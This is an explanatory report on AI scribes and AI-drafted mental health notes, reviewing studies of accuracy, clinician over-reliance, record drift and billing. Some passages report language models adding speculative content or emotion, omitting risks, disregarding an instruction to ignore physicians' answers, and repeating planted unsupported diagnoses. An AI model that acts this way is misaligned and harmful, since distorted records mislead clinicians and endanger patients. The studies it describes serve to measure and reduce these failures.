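Despite these errors, many clinicians see benefits every day. In *Evaluating AI Ambient Voice Technology as a Documentation Assistant in Psychiatry*, Stanton, Aziz and colleagues (2025) found that median administration time at a London child and adolescent mental health clinic fell from 27 to 10 minutes per appointment. Ninety-seven per cent of respondents felt that note-taking had not distracted the clinician. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they were working close to normal hours for the first time in years and were more present with families when they didn't have to look at a laptop.

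The London team's larger follow-up was less encouraging. In *Multi-Site Implementation of AI Ambient Voice Technology in Mental Health* (Stanton, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 37 clinicians recorded their time over 1,085 appointments, half of them with a scribe. Administration took 28% less time with the scribe, but only 60% of clinicians were satisfied with the accuracy of its notes, compared with 93% for notes they had written themselves. In the first pilot, clinicians had rated the scribe's notes as more accurate than their own. The follow-up covered 13 kinds of task, mostly parts of assessments for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which may be harder to summarise than the medication reviews and other appointments in the first pilot.

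Clinicians' satisfaction with their own notes doesn't prove that the notes are accurate. Roth and Ayers concede that human mental status examinations have well-documented reliability problems. In one Berlin interview, the human report recorded that the patient had remembered all three words in a memory test. The recording showed that he had not, and the app got this right. Parker thinks that a scribe, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker, who might otherwise write up a visit two days later.

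Studies disagree on whether AI notes are better than clinicians' notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a hospital outpatient trial, raters gave AI notes 37.1 points out of 40 and clinicians' notes for the same appointments 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate, and the trial compared only 18 pairs of notes. A larger comparison cited by Fox and colleagues, with eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers, found the AI notes worse on every measure. The rating scale used in such studies is also not very reliable. When two people used it to rate the same 220 emergency department notes, their scores barely correlated (0.07).

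An ambient scribe may let a psychiatrist observe the patient more closely because she doesn't have to type. But what she sees enters the record only if she adds it herself, which takes up some of the time saved.

### Labelling where each statement came from

Roth and Ayers's main proposal for developers is provenance labelling, or marking each statement in a note with its source. A labelled draft might contain "sleeps four hours a night (patient's statement)" and "psychomotor activity normal (inferred from the patient's replies)". The psychiatrist and any later reader would know from the second label that nobody had necessarily watched the patient move. They suggest that the software leave a field empty or ask the clinician to fill it in when the recording can't support it at all. This seems the safer default, because an empty field is hard to mistake for a finding.

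They also want clinicians to be able to switch off each of the three operations separately, so that a psychiatrist could accept help with the history and write her own assessment. Until then, they advise her to record what she saw before reading the draft and, where appropriate, to explain her assessment aloud to the patient so that the tool can transcribe her reasoning. They present all this as clinical judgement, not tested guidance.

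Labels would not help with omissions, since there is no sentence to attach them to. Automatic checking doesn't yet find omissions reliably either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models set to review clinical notes could verify what a note contained, but with few exceptions did little better than chance at detecting what it left out. Labels also wouldn't catch a faulty transcript. The Berlin patient's break-up "five to six years" ago would be labelled "patient's statement", which might make the error more convincing. A psychiatrist who reads a labelled diagnosis before forming her own view may still be influenced by it.

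Cameras would narrow the gap in the evidence, since software can't detect slowed movement from a transcript but might from video. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with video input got 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated medication histories, and 10 of those errors were omissions. But recording a drug's name and strength is much simpler than judging whether a person moves unusually slowly. Roth and Ayers point out that findings from video are still inferences, and that clinicians may question them less because they are more plausible.

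The labels could be wrong too, if the same kind of model that drafted a sentence also labels where it came from. They also have to reach the people who need them. The head of the service in Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council area, told the CELCIS webinar that social workers there edit the text from a tool called Magic Notes and then copy it into the council's own record system. If the labels were lost in the copying, a colleague opening the file a year later would not see what the social worker had seen.

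## Talkspace's note-writing tool and the problem of clinician review

The online therapy company Talkspace relies on therapists to catch errors made by its note-writing tool, Smart Notes. The company launched the tool in April 2024 for therapy by text message and extended it over the next two months to eligible live sessions and to all its therapists. McCrudden and colleagues, who all work for Talkspace, studied the tool's first year.

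A therapist can request a Smart Note after a session if she and the client have both agreed to use the tool. Redaction software removes names and other identifying details from the messages or transcript. The app then sends the remaining text, the client's treatment plan and instructions to an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure service. The model returns a draft, which the therapist reviews, edits and submits as the record of the session.

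Over nearly a year, 1,528 therapists submitted 286,911 of these notes. After the full launch, an average of 94% of full-time therapists and 72% of contract therapists used the tool each week. They could still write notes the old way, so these figures are good evidence that most of them found the tool helpful, but much weaker evidence that the notes were correct.

Two design choices matter most for that question. A target of 90% similarity between drafts and submitted notes guided the wording of the model's instructions, and therapists must make at least one edit to every draft, which the app asks for if they try to submit the text unchanged. McCrudden and colleagues describe the editing rule as a way to stop therapists from passively accepting drafts, but they mention no minimum size for the edit, so deleting a comma would presumably be enough.

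### Ratings from a small share of the notes

After submitting a note, therapists could give it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. About 98% of the ratings were positive, but therapists rated only 30,519 of the 286,911 notes, or about 11%. McCrudden and colleagues give a lower share, 6.5%, because they divide by a total of 466,139 Smart Notes. They don't explain why the two totals differ.

They acknowledge that the therapists who rated notes may not be typical, but point out that therapists could also complain in anonymous surveys, where 120 of 126 comments about the tool were positive.

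Even if therapists had rated every note, the ratings would have missed any errors they didn't notice. Therapists who gave a thumbs-down could choose from three reasons: too many edits needed, an inaccurate summary or poor formatting. None of these clearly covers a draft that left something out. Therapists cited inaccuracy in 275 ratings, or 0.9% of the notes they rated.

Closer checks of other tools have found far more problems. *Ambient AI in Medicine*, by the medical records vendor Praxis EMR, describes one in which physicians assessed 356 AI-generated notes from a real-world pilot in detail. They found accidental omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. The tool and the type of care were different, so the results can't be used to estimate how many errors Talkspace's therapists missed, but they do suggest that an optional thumbs-up is a poor substitute for a detailed check.

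### What 93% similarity can show

Talkspace compared drafts with submitted notes using the Dice-Sørensen coefficient, a measure of how much two texts overlap. Counted by word, it is:

similarity = 2 × words in common ÷ (words in the draft + words in the submitted note)

Scores range from 0% for texts with no words in common to 100% for identical texts. Software can count short runs of letters instead of words, and McCrudden and colleagues don't specify which they used.

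Suppose a 200-word draft says that a client "denies" suicidal thoughts, though he reported them. The therapist changes "denies" to "reports". The two texts still share 199 words, so their similarity is 2 × 199 ÷ 400, or 99.5%. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" would give the same score.

| What the therapist does with a 200-word draft | Is the submitted note right? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one word of style in an accurate draft | Yes | 99.5% |
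| Corrects "denies" to "reports" | Yes | 99.5% |
| Changes one word of style and misses the wrong "denies" | No | 99.5% |
| Adds 30 words about a risk that the draft left out | Yes | 93.0% |

The first three notes score the same, although one contains a dangerous error. The measure can even mislead developers, because the score falls when a therapist adds a missing warning but stays high when the therapist overlooks the omission.

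The actual average was 93%, with weekly averages between 83% and 95%. That is too low for every therapist to have changed only a comma. In a 200-word note, 93% could mean that the therapist replaced 14 words. But the average would be the same if therapists changed one word in half the notes and 27 in the other half. The share of notes with only a trivial edit would be more informative than the average, and Talkspace could calculate it from data it already has.

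McCrudden and colleagues interpret the high similarity as a sign that therapists didn't need to make many edits. They add that mandatory review ensured that therapists corrected any note below clinical standards. Both claims may be true, but a low number of edits is evidence of accuracy only if therapists did correct the substandard notes.

Talkspace isn't unusual in using such a measure. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers commonly use edit distance, a count of the changes between two texts, to study AI-drafted replies to patients. A stricter test compares the draft with what a clinician would have written without it, so a clinician's inattention can't raise the score. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that Dartmouth researchers did this for patient messages, analysing 146,000 real conversations.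 They found that AI drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

### Experiments with planted errors

In the experiment closest to note-checking, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. One draft treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug, and 15 of the 20 didn't catch it. Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

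The results also bear on Talkspace's one-edit rule. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one in five must have edited the draft and left the error in. The study had no comparison group writing replies from scratch, so it can't show how many mistakes the physicians would have made without AI.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested the effect of wrong AI advice on diagnosis. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.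 About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, but the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

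However, the control group received correct advice rather than none. That advice may have improved the control group's results, so the trial probably overstates how much worse the physicians in the other group did than they would have done alone.

People may be especially vulnerable to a bad suggestion after many good ones have built up their trust. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. A therapist who has read forty good drafts in a row is in a similar position when the next draft omits something important.

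Not every group defers this much. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. But the paper also cites a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI overall and more when it was right. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial of an intake chatbot, found no detectable sign in physicians' notes that the physicians had adopted the chatbot's assessments.

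Most of this research concerns physical illness. An experiment on autism comes nearer to mental health care, although its participants were paediatric clinicians and its software was an older kind that labels text instead of writing it. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to judge four real cases each, two of them with the software's suggestions. When the software was wrong, trainees were right in none of four decisions and fully trained clinicians in four of six. This is consistent with less experienced people deferring more, but ten decisions are too few to establish it.

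### From diagnosis to checking a note

A therapist checking a note has an advantage over the physicians in these experiments, because she took part in the session and may recognise an invented detail at once. The physicians had only a written case, and the right diagnosis was often uncertain. The diagnostic trials may therefore overstate how often false statements in a note would mislead therapists.

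*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them. The trial in Pakistan mainly tested errors of commission, so it offers little evidence on how often therapists overlook something missing from a note. Talkspace let therapists submit a Smart Note in a later week than the session, when they would remember less of it. McCrudden and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

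Notes should be easier to check in text-message therapy, because the original conversation is in writing. But about three-quarters of full-time therapists' Smart Notes came from live sessions.

Serious errors were also much more common in the experiments than they are likely to be in a good scribe's notes. More than a fifth of the drafts in the physicians' message-checking task were faulty. If errors are rarer in practice, fewer patients will be at risk, but each error may be harder to catch because the reader has stopped expecting one. The evidence doesn't show that therapists miss 65% of errors, but it does justify measuring what share they miss before treating a signature as proof that a note is accurate.

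### More sessions in the same working hours

A therapist also needs time to review a draft properly. Talkspace compared six months after the launch of Smart Notes with the same months a year earlier. Full-time therapists' completed sessions rose from 15.5 to 16.5 a week, and their clients from 18.0 to 19.4. Contract therapists' sessions rose from 3.91 to 4.06, and their clients from 5.48 to 5.91. Neither group's working hours changed significantly. Talkspace's *How AI Can Support Very Human Mental Health Care* presents this as evidence that the tool saved therapists time.

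But "working hours" here means time on video calls, time spent sending messages and, for full-time staff, vacation. It excludes documentation, which the platform couldn't measure. The study therefore didn't directly measure the time the tool was supposed to save, or how long therapists spent reviewing drafts.

McCrudden and colleagues' claims are more cautious than those in the company's public article. They state that their study design can't show that Smart Notes caused the increase, and that their supplementary analysis supports other explanations, such as natural growth in caseloads. The comparison also included 1,698 contract therapists, at least 332 of whom never used the tool. McCrudden and colleagues called the tool an "effective solution" in the abstract of an earlier version, submitted in September 2025, but in the published abstract they call such tools "feasible and acceptable".

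One extra session a week is unlikely to crowd out review by itself, but managers may treat all the time saved as room for more clients. Suppose a therapist with 16 sessions a week now spends four minutes on each note instead of 12, saving 128 minutes. If her manager adds two 50-minute sessions, these and their notes take 108 minutes, leaving her 20 minutes to check 18 notes more closely. She also has two more conversations to keep apart in her memory. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) warns practices against "booking the reclaimed minutes as pure profit" while skipping the review that the time was meant for.

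Evidence from pathology suggests that time pressure can make the errors caused by wrong advice larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from AI. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice. In 29 others, good advice led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth when the experts were rushed. The study doesn't show how much faster a therapist can review notes before she starts to miss things, but it is a reason to record review time when a clinic raises caseloads.

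### Ways to strengthen review

For psychiatric notes, Roth and Ayers recommend that clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's output. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first.

The results were less clear-cut in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a study of 70 clinicians by Everett, Bunning and colleagues. It compared physicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first with physicians who wrote down their own first. Overall scores were similar, at 85% and 82%, but the AI-first group did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial therefore can't show how well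 judging first protects clinicians when the AI is wrong. Among physicians who judged first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw the AI's answer.

The same trial found that physicians' answers also influenced the AI, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard them. When physicians entered their answers first, the AI's list included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

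Before opening the draft of a session note, a therapist could write two or three lines covering any risk, anything unusual and what she and the client agreed. This takes about a minute and gives her something to check the draft against, which should help most with omissions. She should keep those lines out of the tool until she has read the draft, or the model may repeat them.

Training and warnings are cheaper, but the evidence for them is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people adopt fewer of an AI's mistakes, but its experiments used a fictitious task with made-up diseases. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training and were still vulnerable. Scepticism may not help much. In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a wrong AI classification swayed most physicians regardless of how reliable they thought the system was. Explanations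 don't reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and showing them visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Services could also plant errors in practice drafts to measure how well their own staff review notes, much as Biro and colleagues did. Suppose a clinic plants 40 errors and its therapists catch 14, or 35%. If the same therapists correct seven real errors per 100 notes, the clinic can estimate that those 100 drafts contained about 20 errors (7 ÷ 0.35) and that 13 got through. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and therapists who know about the test may read more carefully than usual. The practice drafts must stay out of real patients' files. Biro and colleagues showed that such a test can expose weak review, but they didn't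 examine whether repeating it makes people better at catching errors.

The most direct check is to compare a random sample of drafts and signed notes with recordings of the sessions. If a warning is on the recording but missing from the draft, the software failed, and if it is also missing from the signed note, the clinician's review failed too. Such audits take skilled staff, intrude on clients' privacy, and need large samples to detect rare failures. If auditors check 300 random notes and find no missing suicide warning, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Across Talkspace's 286,911 notes, that would be nearly 2,900 notes with a missing warning. Auditors could learn more from the same effort by including extra sessions in which clients talked about suicide or abuse.

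Talkspace stores session data in encrypted form, so it may be able to run such an audit. Five of its licensed clinicians evaluated the tool against a checklist that included diagnosis, treatment goals and the assessment of high-risk clients, but McCrudden and colleagues don't report the scores. The abstract of the earlier version stated that an internal audit of randomly chosen notes had "confirmed the positive impact on note quality", but that sentence isn't in the published abstract.

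## Two studies of how language models change the record

A therapist who checks every draft carefully can still miss a change that shows up only across thousands of notes. Two studies published in 2026 come closest to measuring this kind of record drift in mental health. One compared more than 20,000 notes from primary care practices in the Boston area, but its researchers had no recordings of the visits. The other covered only 63 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Rüdersdorf, Germany, but its researchers could compare each note with the original.

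### Boston: more symptoms, fewer depression codes

*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* looked at 20,302 annual check-ups in two large hospital systems. Castro and colleagues drew about 5,075 notes for each of four groups: visits with an AI scribe, with a human scribe, with no scribe in the same period, and with no scribe in the previous year. They matched the patients on age, sex, race and earlier depression diagnoses.

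All the patients had filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. The average score was 1.2 out of 27 in every group, and about 5% of each group scored 10 or more, a score that suggests at least moderate depression. The four groups therefore reported similar levels of depression, and most patients reported few or no symptoms.

The researchers had GPT-4o score each note from 0 to 10 for symptoms in six domains: negative valence (such as fear and sadness), positive valence (reward and motivation, including substance use), cognition, social processes, arousal, and movement and sensation. AI-scribed notes scored highest in all six. They scored 0.4 to 0.8 points higher than notes written without a scribe during the same period.

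| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average note length (characters) | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 | 7,489 |
| Average negative valence score | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Depression code at the visit | 9% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Antidepressant prescription | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Mental health referral | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Any of these three | 14% | 17% | 17% | 16% |

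After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of at least one of the three actions were 17% lower with an AI scribe than without a scribe in the same period (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). The odds with a human scribe were not clearly different from those without one (odds ratio 0.97, 0.85 to 1.11).

An odds ratio of 0.83 means that the odds of getting help were 17% lower, not that 17% fewer patients got help. If a patient would have a 17% chance of a code, prescription or referral without a scribe, her odds are 0.17 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.205. Multiplying by 0.83 gives odds of 0.170, which is a probability of 14.5%. That is two or three fewer patients in every hundred, with a confidence interval of about one to four. For a patient with a 60% chance, perhaps because she already takes an antidepressant, the same ratio gives about 55%.

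The study's abstract describes the outcome as a referral, a new diagnosis or an antidepressant prescription, but the full paper counts any depression code at the visit, including one for an illness the doctor has known about for years. The outcome must also include repeat prescriptions, because the paper reports 708 visits with at least one action in the AI group, while those with a depression code (447), a referral (151) or a new antidepressant (52) add up to 650 at most. The outcome therefore mixes responses to new problems with the continuation of old treatment.

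Most of the gap comes from depression codes. Compared with unscribed visits in the same period, the AI group had 157 fewer visits with a depression code, 42 fewer with an antidepressant prescription and one more with a referral. The differences in prescriptions and referrals were not significant. The study is good evidence that doctors with AI scribes coded depression less often, but much weaker evidence that they treated it less.

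### Four possible explanations

Fuller transcription probably explains part of the rise in recorded symptoms. A doctor typing up a check-up from memory may leave out a remark about bad sleep that the software includes. But length can't explain the whole rise, because human scribes wrote the longest notes and their notes scored lower than the AI's.

The scoring method may have contributed too. GPT-4o scored notes that another language model had drafted, and it may score symptoms differently when they are described in standard clinical prose rather than a doctor's abbreviations. The researchers identified AI-scribed notes by a statement that the patient had consented to the tool, and they don't describe removing this statement before scoring. Psychiatrists could have checked for such effects by rating a sample of notes without knowing which were AI-scribed. They would still have needed recordings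 to tell whether patients had mentioned more symptoms or the notes had just included more of them.

The fall in codes could reflect which doctors used the scribes. The hospitals introduced the software unevenly, and Castro and colleagues had no data on individual clinicians. Despite the matching, 17% of patients in the AI group had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with 20% in the unscribed group. The statistical model adjusts for that difference but can't adjust for doctors' habits. If the doctors who took up AI scribes had always coded depression less often, their patients would have fewer old codes as well as fewer new ones, as the AI group did.

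Another possibility is that doctors think less about a case when they don't write it up. Castro and colleagues compare this with pilots losing proficiency after autopilot was introduced. A family doctor in a Dutch study, *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), similarly said that summarising was part of clinical reasoning and that the tool could take it away. But doctors with human scribes don't write their notes either, and they acted about as often as doctors without scribes. There would have to be some other difference between the two kinds of scribe, such as doctors reading a human scribe's draft more critically. The adjusted confidence intervals for the two kinds also overlap, so the contrast between them is less certain than the estimates of 0.83 and 0.97 suggest.

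Finally, doctors may have acted in ways the study didn't count. A doctor might advise a patient to go back to her old therapist, or arrange to see her again in a month, without entering a code or an order. The AI's longer note might describe this advice. Reading the plans in a few hundred notes would show how often it happened.

The choice of doctors seems the hardest of the four to rule out. A trial that randomly assigned scribes to doctors could rule it out, although Castro and colleagues think the tools may already have spread too widely for such a trial.

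The Dutch study found the opposite change in symptoms. Observers followed 12 family doctors through 535 consultations, for two days without a scribe and two days with one. With a scribe, the section of the note on the patient's complaints was 15% longer and the plan was 57% longer, but notes listed 20% fewer symptoms. The Dutch team counted symptoms, whereas the Boston team had a model score their severity, and the software and language probably differed too. Notes can also get shorter with a scribe, as they did by about 690 characters in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. A hospital therefore can't assume that its records will change as Boston's did.

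### Rüdersdorf: rewriting notes for patients

Psychiatric notes are full of abbreviations and technical terms that can alarm or confuse patients. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues tested whether a language model could rewrite such notes in plain, empathetic language. They took 63 outpatient notes by 19 psychiatrists, removed identifying details and translated them into English. They told the model to include only information stated explicitly in the note. Three psychiatrists then compared the new versions with the originals.

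The average note grew from 87.5 words to 121.8, an increase of 39%, although the model had no new information to add. The psychiatrists sorted the errors into five types:

- **Clinical misinterpretation.** "No suicidality" became a statement that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts".
- **Attribution.** A patient struggled to set boundaries with her mother, and the new version gave this difficulty to her father.
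- **Content distortion.** A note mentioned that the patient's family doctor was going on holiday. The model added that this might affect her care.
- **Abbreviations and terms.** A prescription for escitalopram 20 mg included "n3", a package size. The model turned this into three times a day.
- **Structure and syntax.** A patient had stopped taking paracetamol to harm herself. In the new version, she seemed to have stopped an ordinary medicine.

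The change from "No suicidality" to a statement that the patient "does not express" suicidal thoughts is easy to overlook because both versions sound reassuring. The new version rules out less, because suicidality in psychiatry covers intentions and behaviour as well as thoughts. It also replaces the psychiatrist's judgement with a description of what the patient said, which would also be true of a patient who had hidden her plans from everyone.

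All three psychiatrists also coded the same 20 notes and found 134 errors, or 6.7 per note. Speculative additions were the most common type, with 55 errors across 19 of the 20 notes. But agreement between the psychiatrists was only 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.67. The five types of error are therefore more useful than the count. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues say the count describes their sample and doesn't estimate how often such errors occur in general.

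The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, since replaced by newer models. The researchers expect newer models to make fewer attribution and distortion errors, and a current model would probably interpret "n3" better too. It is less clear whether better models would stop adding emotion. In one note, "forgot appointment, apologizes" became a patient who "expressed regret". The researchers had asked for empathetic language, so the model may have added the emotion partly because it was following instructions. In that case, the added emotion would be an alignment risk more than an ordinary error, and the remedy would be to change the request.

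The comparison has further limits. The psychiatrists had written the notes for colleagues, and translation may have changed some meanings before the model saw them. No clinician corrected the output before the researchers counted the errors, though a clinic would presumably require this. But the researchers had the original of every sentence, so they could show that the model had introduced the changes, which was not possible in the Boston study.

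### How small changes could accumulate

A rewritten note does limited harm if the original stays in the file and people read it, but the change matters more once later documents draw on the new version. For example, a referral letter might repeat that a patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". A hospital's software might then summarise the letter as "no current suicidal thoughts", and a nurse might paste this into her own assessment. The psychiatrist's finding would have become narrower, then more definite, without anyone asking the patient about it.

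Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested part of this process in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, using the records of 300 hospital admissions from before language models. They inserted AI-written summaries between the original notes, then had seven recent models write an account of each hospital stay. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of text copied from earlier human notes.

The AI summaries made the final accounts slightly worse. When the summaries made up a quarter of the record, the final accounts' overlap with the account written by the patient's clinicians fell by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points across the seven models, compared with records containing copied text. For the main model, the share of statements in the final accounts that the clinicians' account supported fell by 3.7 points. The researchers describe the effect as modest, about half the normal variation between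 two runs of the same model.

They also tested whether AI wording caused the damage by having a model rephrase the copied human notes while keeping their content. The rephrasing made almost no difference. The damage apparently came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their style, so a clinic that edits its drafts to sound more human may not solve the problem.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added a possible diagnosis that the rest of the record didn't support. The main model repeated it in 25% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it rarely does. Across five other models, rates ranged from about 3% to 31%. The models almost always kept the word "possible" or something like it, as their instructions required. Standard measures of summary quality barely changed, so a developer relying on them would not have noticed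 the problem.

The two models whose accounts had the highest accuracy ratings repeated these diagnoses most often. A model that picks up more of the record also picks up more of what shouldn't be there, so better models may not solve this either. A clinician reviewed 24 of the planted diagnoses and judged 14 truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the final account, and the clinician thought five of them would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

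These were physical illnesses, the researchers created the AI text themselves, and they tested a single round. Whether errors pile up over many rounds depends on how many enter and how many survive. If each round adds *a* stray diagnoses per record on average, and a share *k* of those already there survives, the average number eventually settles at:

stray diagnoses per record = a ÷ (1 − k)

Suppose each round adds a stray diagnosis to one record in ten. If a quarter of these errors remain after each round, the total levels off at about 13 per 100 records. If staff copy old text forward and 90% remain, it levels off at 100 per 100 records. Copying could therefore do more harm than repeated summarising, even though it changes no words.

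A slower loop could form if developers train new models on notes that older models drafted, because the older models' writing patterns may become the new standard. Liu and colleagues cite research in which models trained on their own output got worse over successive generations. That research didn't study clinical records, so applying it to psychiatric notes is still an inference. Clinicians' edits offer limited protection if the signed notes remain very similar to the drafts, as they did at Talkspace.

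Evidence that wording is becoming more uniform is also indirect. In the Boston figures, AI-scribed notes varied least in length relative to their average. The standard deviation was 33% of the average for these notes, compared with 43% for human-scribed notes and 63% for notes from the same period without a scribe. But notes of similar length can differ greatly in wording, and Castro and colleagues didn't measure differences in wording.

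The worry about stigmatising language also rests mostly on inference. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* warns that terms such as "drug addict" and "non-compliant" can be copied into later notes and influence many clinicians. According to *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, earlier research found that "substance abuser" provokes more negative attitudes in clinicians than "substance use disorder" does. The paper says that models trained on human notes are likely to inherit such language, but could also be used to reduce it. An AI scribe that always wrote "substance use disorder" would improve the record, unless the next clinician needed the patient's own words.

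### Scribes and billing codes

American clinicians are often paid according to how complex a visit was, and the note has to justify the code they bill. A tool that records more detail can therefore raise the price of a visit even if the care is the same.

The best-controlled evidence comes from the University of California, San Francisco. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians, comparing billing changes between those who adopted a scribe and those who didn't. Adopters billed 0.04 more relative value units per visit, the units US payers use to price medical work. They billed 1.81 more units per week, partly because they also saw 0.8 more patients. The weekly increase is worth about $3,044 a year per physician, and insurers didn't reject more of their claims. The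 study can't show whether adopters had started billing accurately for work they used to underreport or were now overstating it.

Other estimates differ widely. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* puts the extra revenue from seeing more patients at $167 a month per clinician. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute report that puts the figure at $1,004 a month per provider at one health system.

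Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* gives mental health figures from six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Among returning patients with mental and behavioural disorders, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose from 63.1% in 2021 to 72.6% in 2024. The share also rose for every other group of diagnoses. But the study didn't compare these systems with ones that didn't use scribes, and the rules for choosing billing levels had changed in 2021. Trilliant Health thinks better documentation is a more likely cause than fraud, but its data don't show which is responsible, or whether scribes caused the increase at all.

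Insurers and hospitals interpret the trend in ways that suit them. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a Blue Cross Blue Shield estimate that AI-assisted coding had added $942 million to costs through 2025, a figure that covers more than scribes. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such accusations unsubstantiated and points to an older, sicker population. According to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, insurers and providers in a Peterson institute working group agreed that billing levels had risen, particularly in 2025, but good data for that year were still missing.

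Dai, Kvedar and Polsky write in *Policy brief* (2025) that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began reducing many high-level claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them. A psychiatrist who writes brief notes by hand could then be paid less for the same work, so she has a reason to adopt an AI scribe whatever its effect on the record.

The billing research seems to conflict with the Boston study, where depression codes became less common. The policy brief cites a cancer practice that documented 4.1 diagnoses per visit with scribes, up from 3.0. Both results could be right, since the settings differ and a longer list of diagnoses could still leave out depression. Anyone who uses diagnosis codes to track how common depression is, or how often doctors recognise it, needs to know which clinics had changed their software.

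### What a test for record drift would need

A clinic could test whether its scribe changes over time by running a fixed set of recorded sessions through it every few months and after each update. The sessions could be recorded with actors, or with patients who consent. Because the words would be the same each time, any lasting change in the drafts would have to come from the tool. Models vary from run to run, so the clinic would need several drafts per recording to distinguish lasting changes from chance.

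Fixed recordings can't show how clinicians change their behaviour as they get used to a scribe. To study that, researchers would also need a new random sample of real sessions each quarter, with each session's recording, draft and signed note. In a policy brief, Dai and colleagues propose random audits of this kind, comparing audio with signed notes. Many services couldn't run them at present. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warns in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) that some tools may not keep recordings or transcripts, which limits independent checks of their accuracy.

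The third requirement is a comparison with notes that clinicians wrote without help. A service could randomly choose sessions in which the scribe is turned off, so that the same clinicians write both kinds of note. This would remove the main weakness of the Boston study. In a smaller group of sessions, clinicians could write their own note before seeing the draft, giving researchers two accounts of the same conversation. A clinic that switches everyone to the scribe at once can no longer make a fair comparison.

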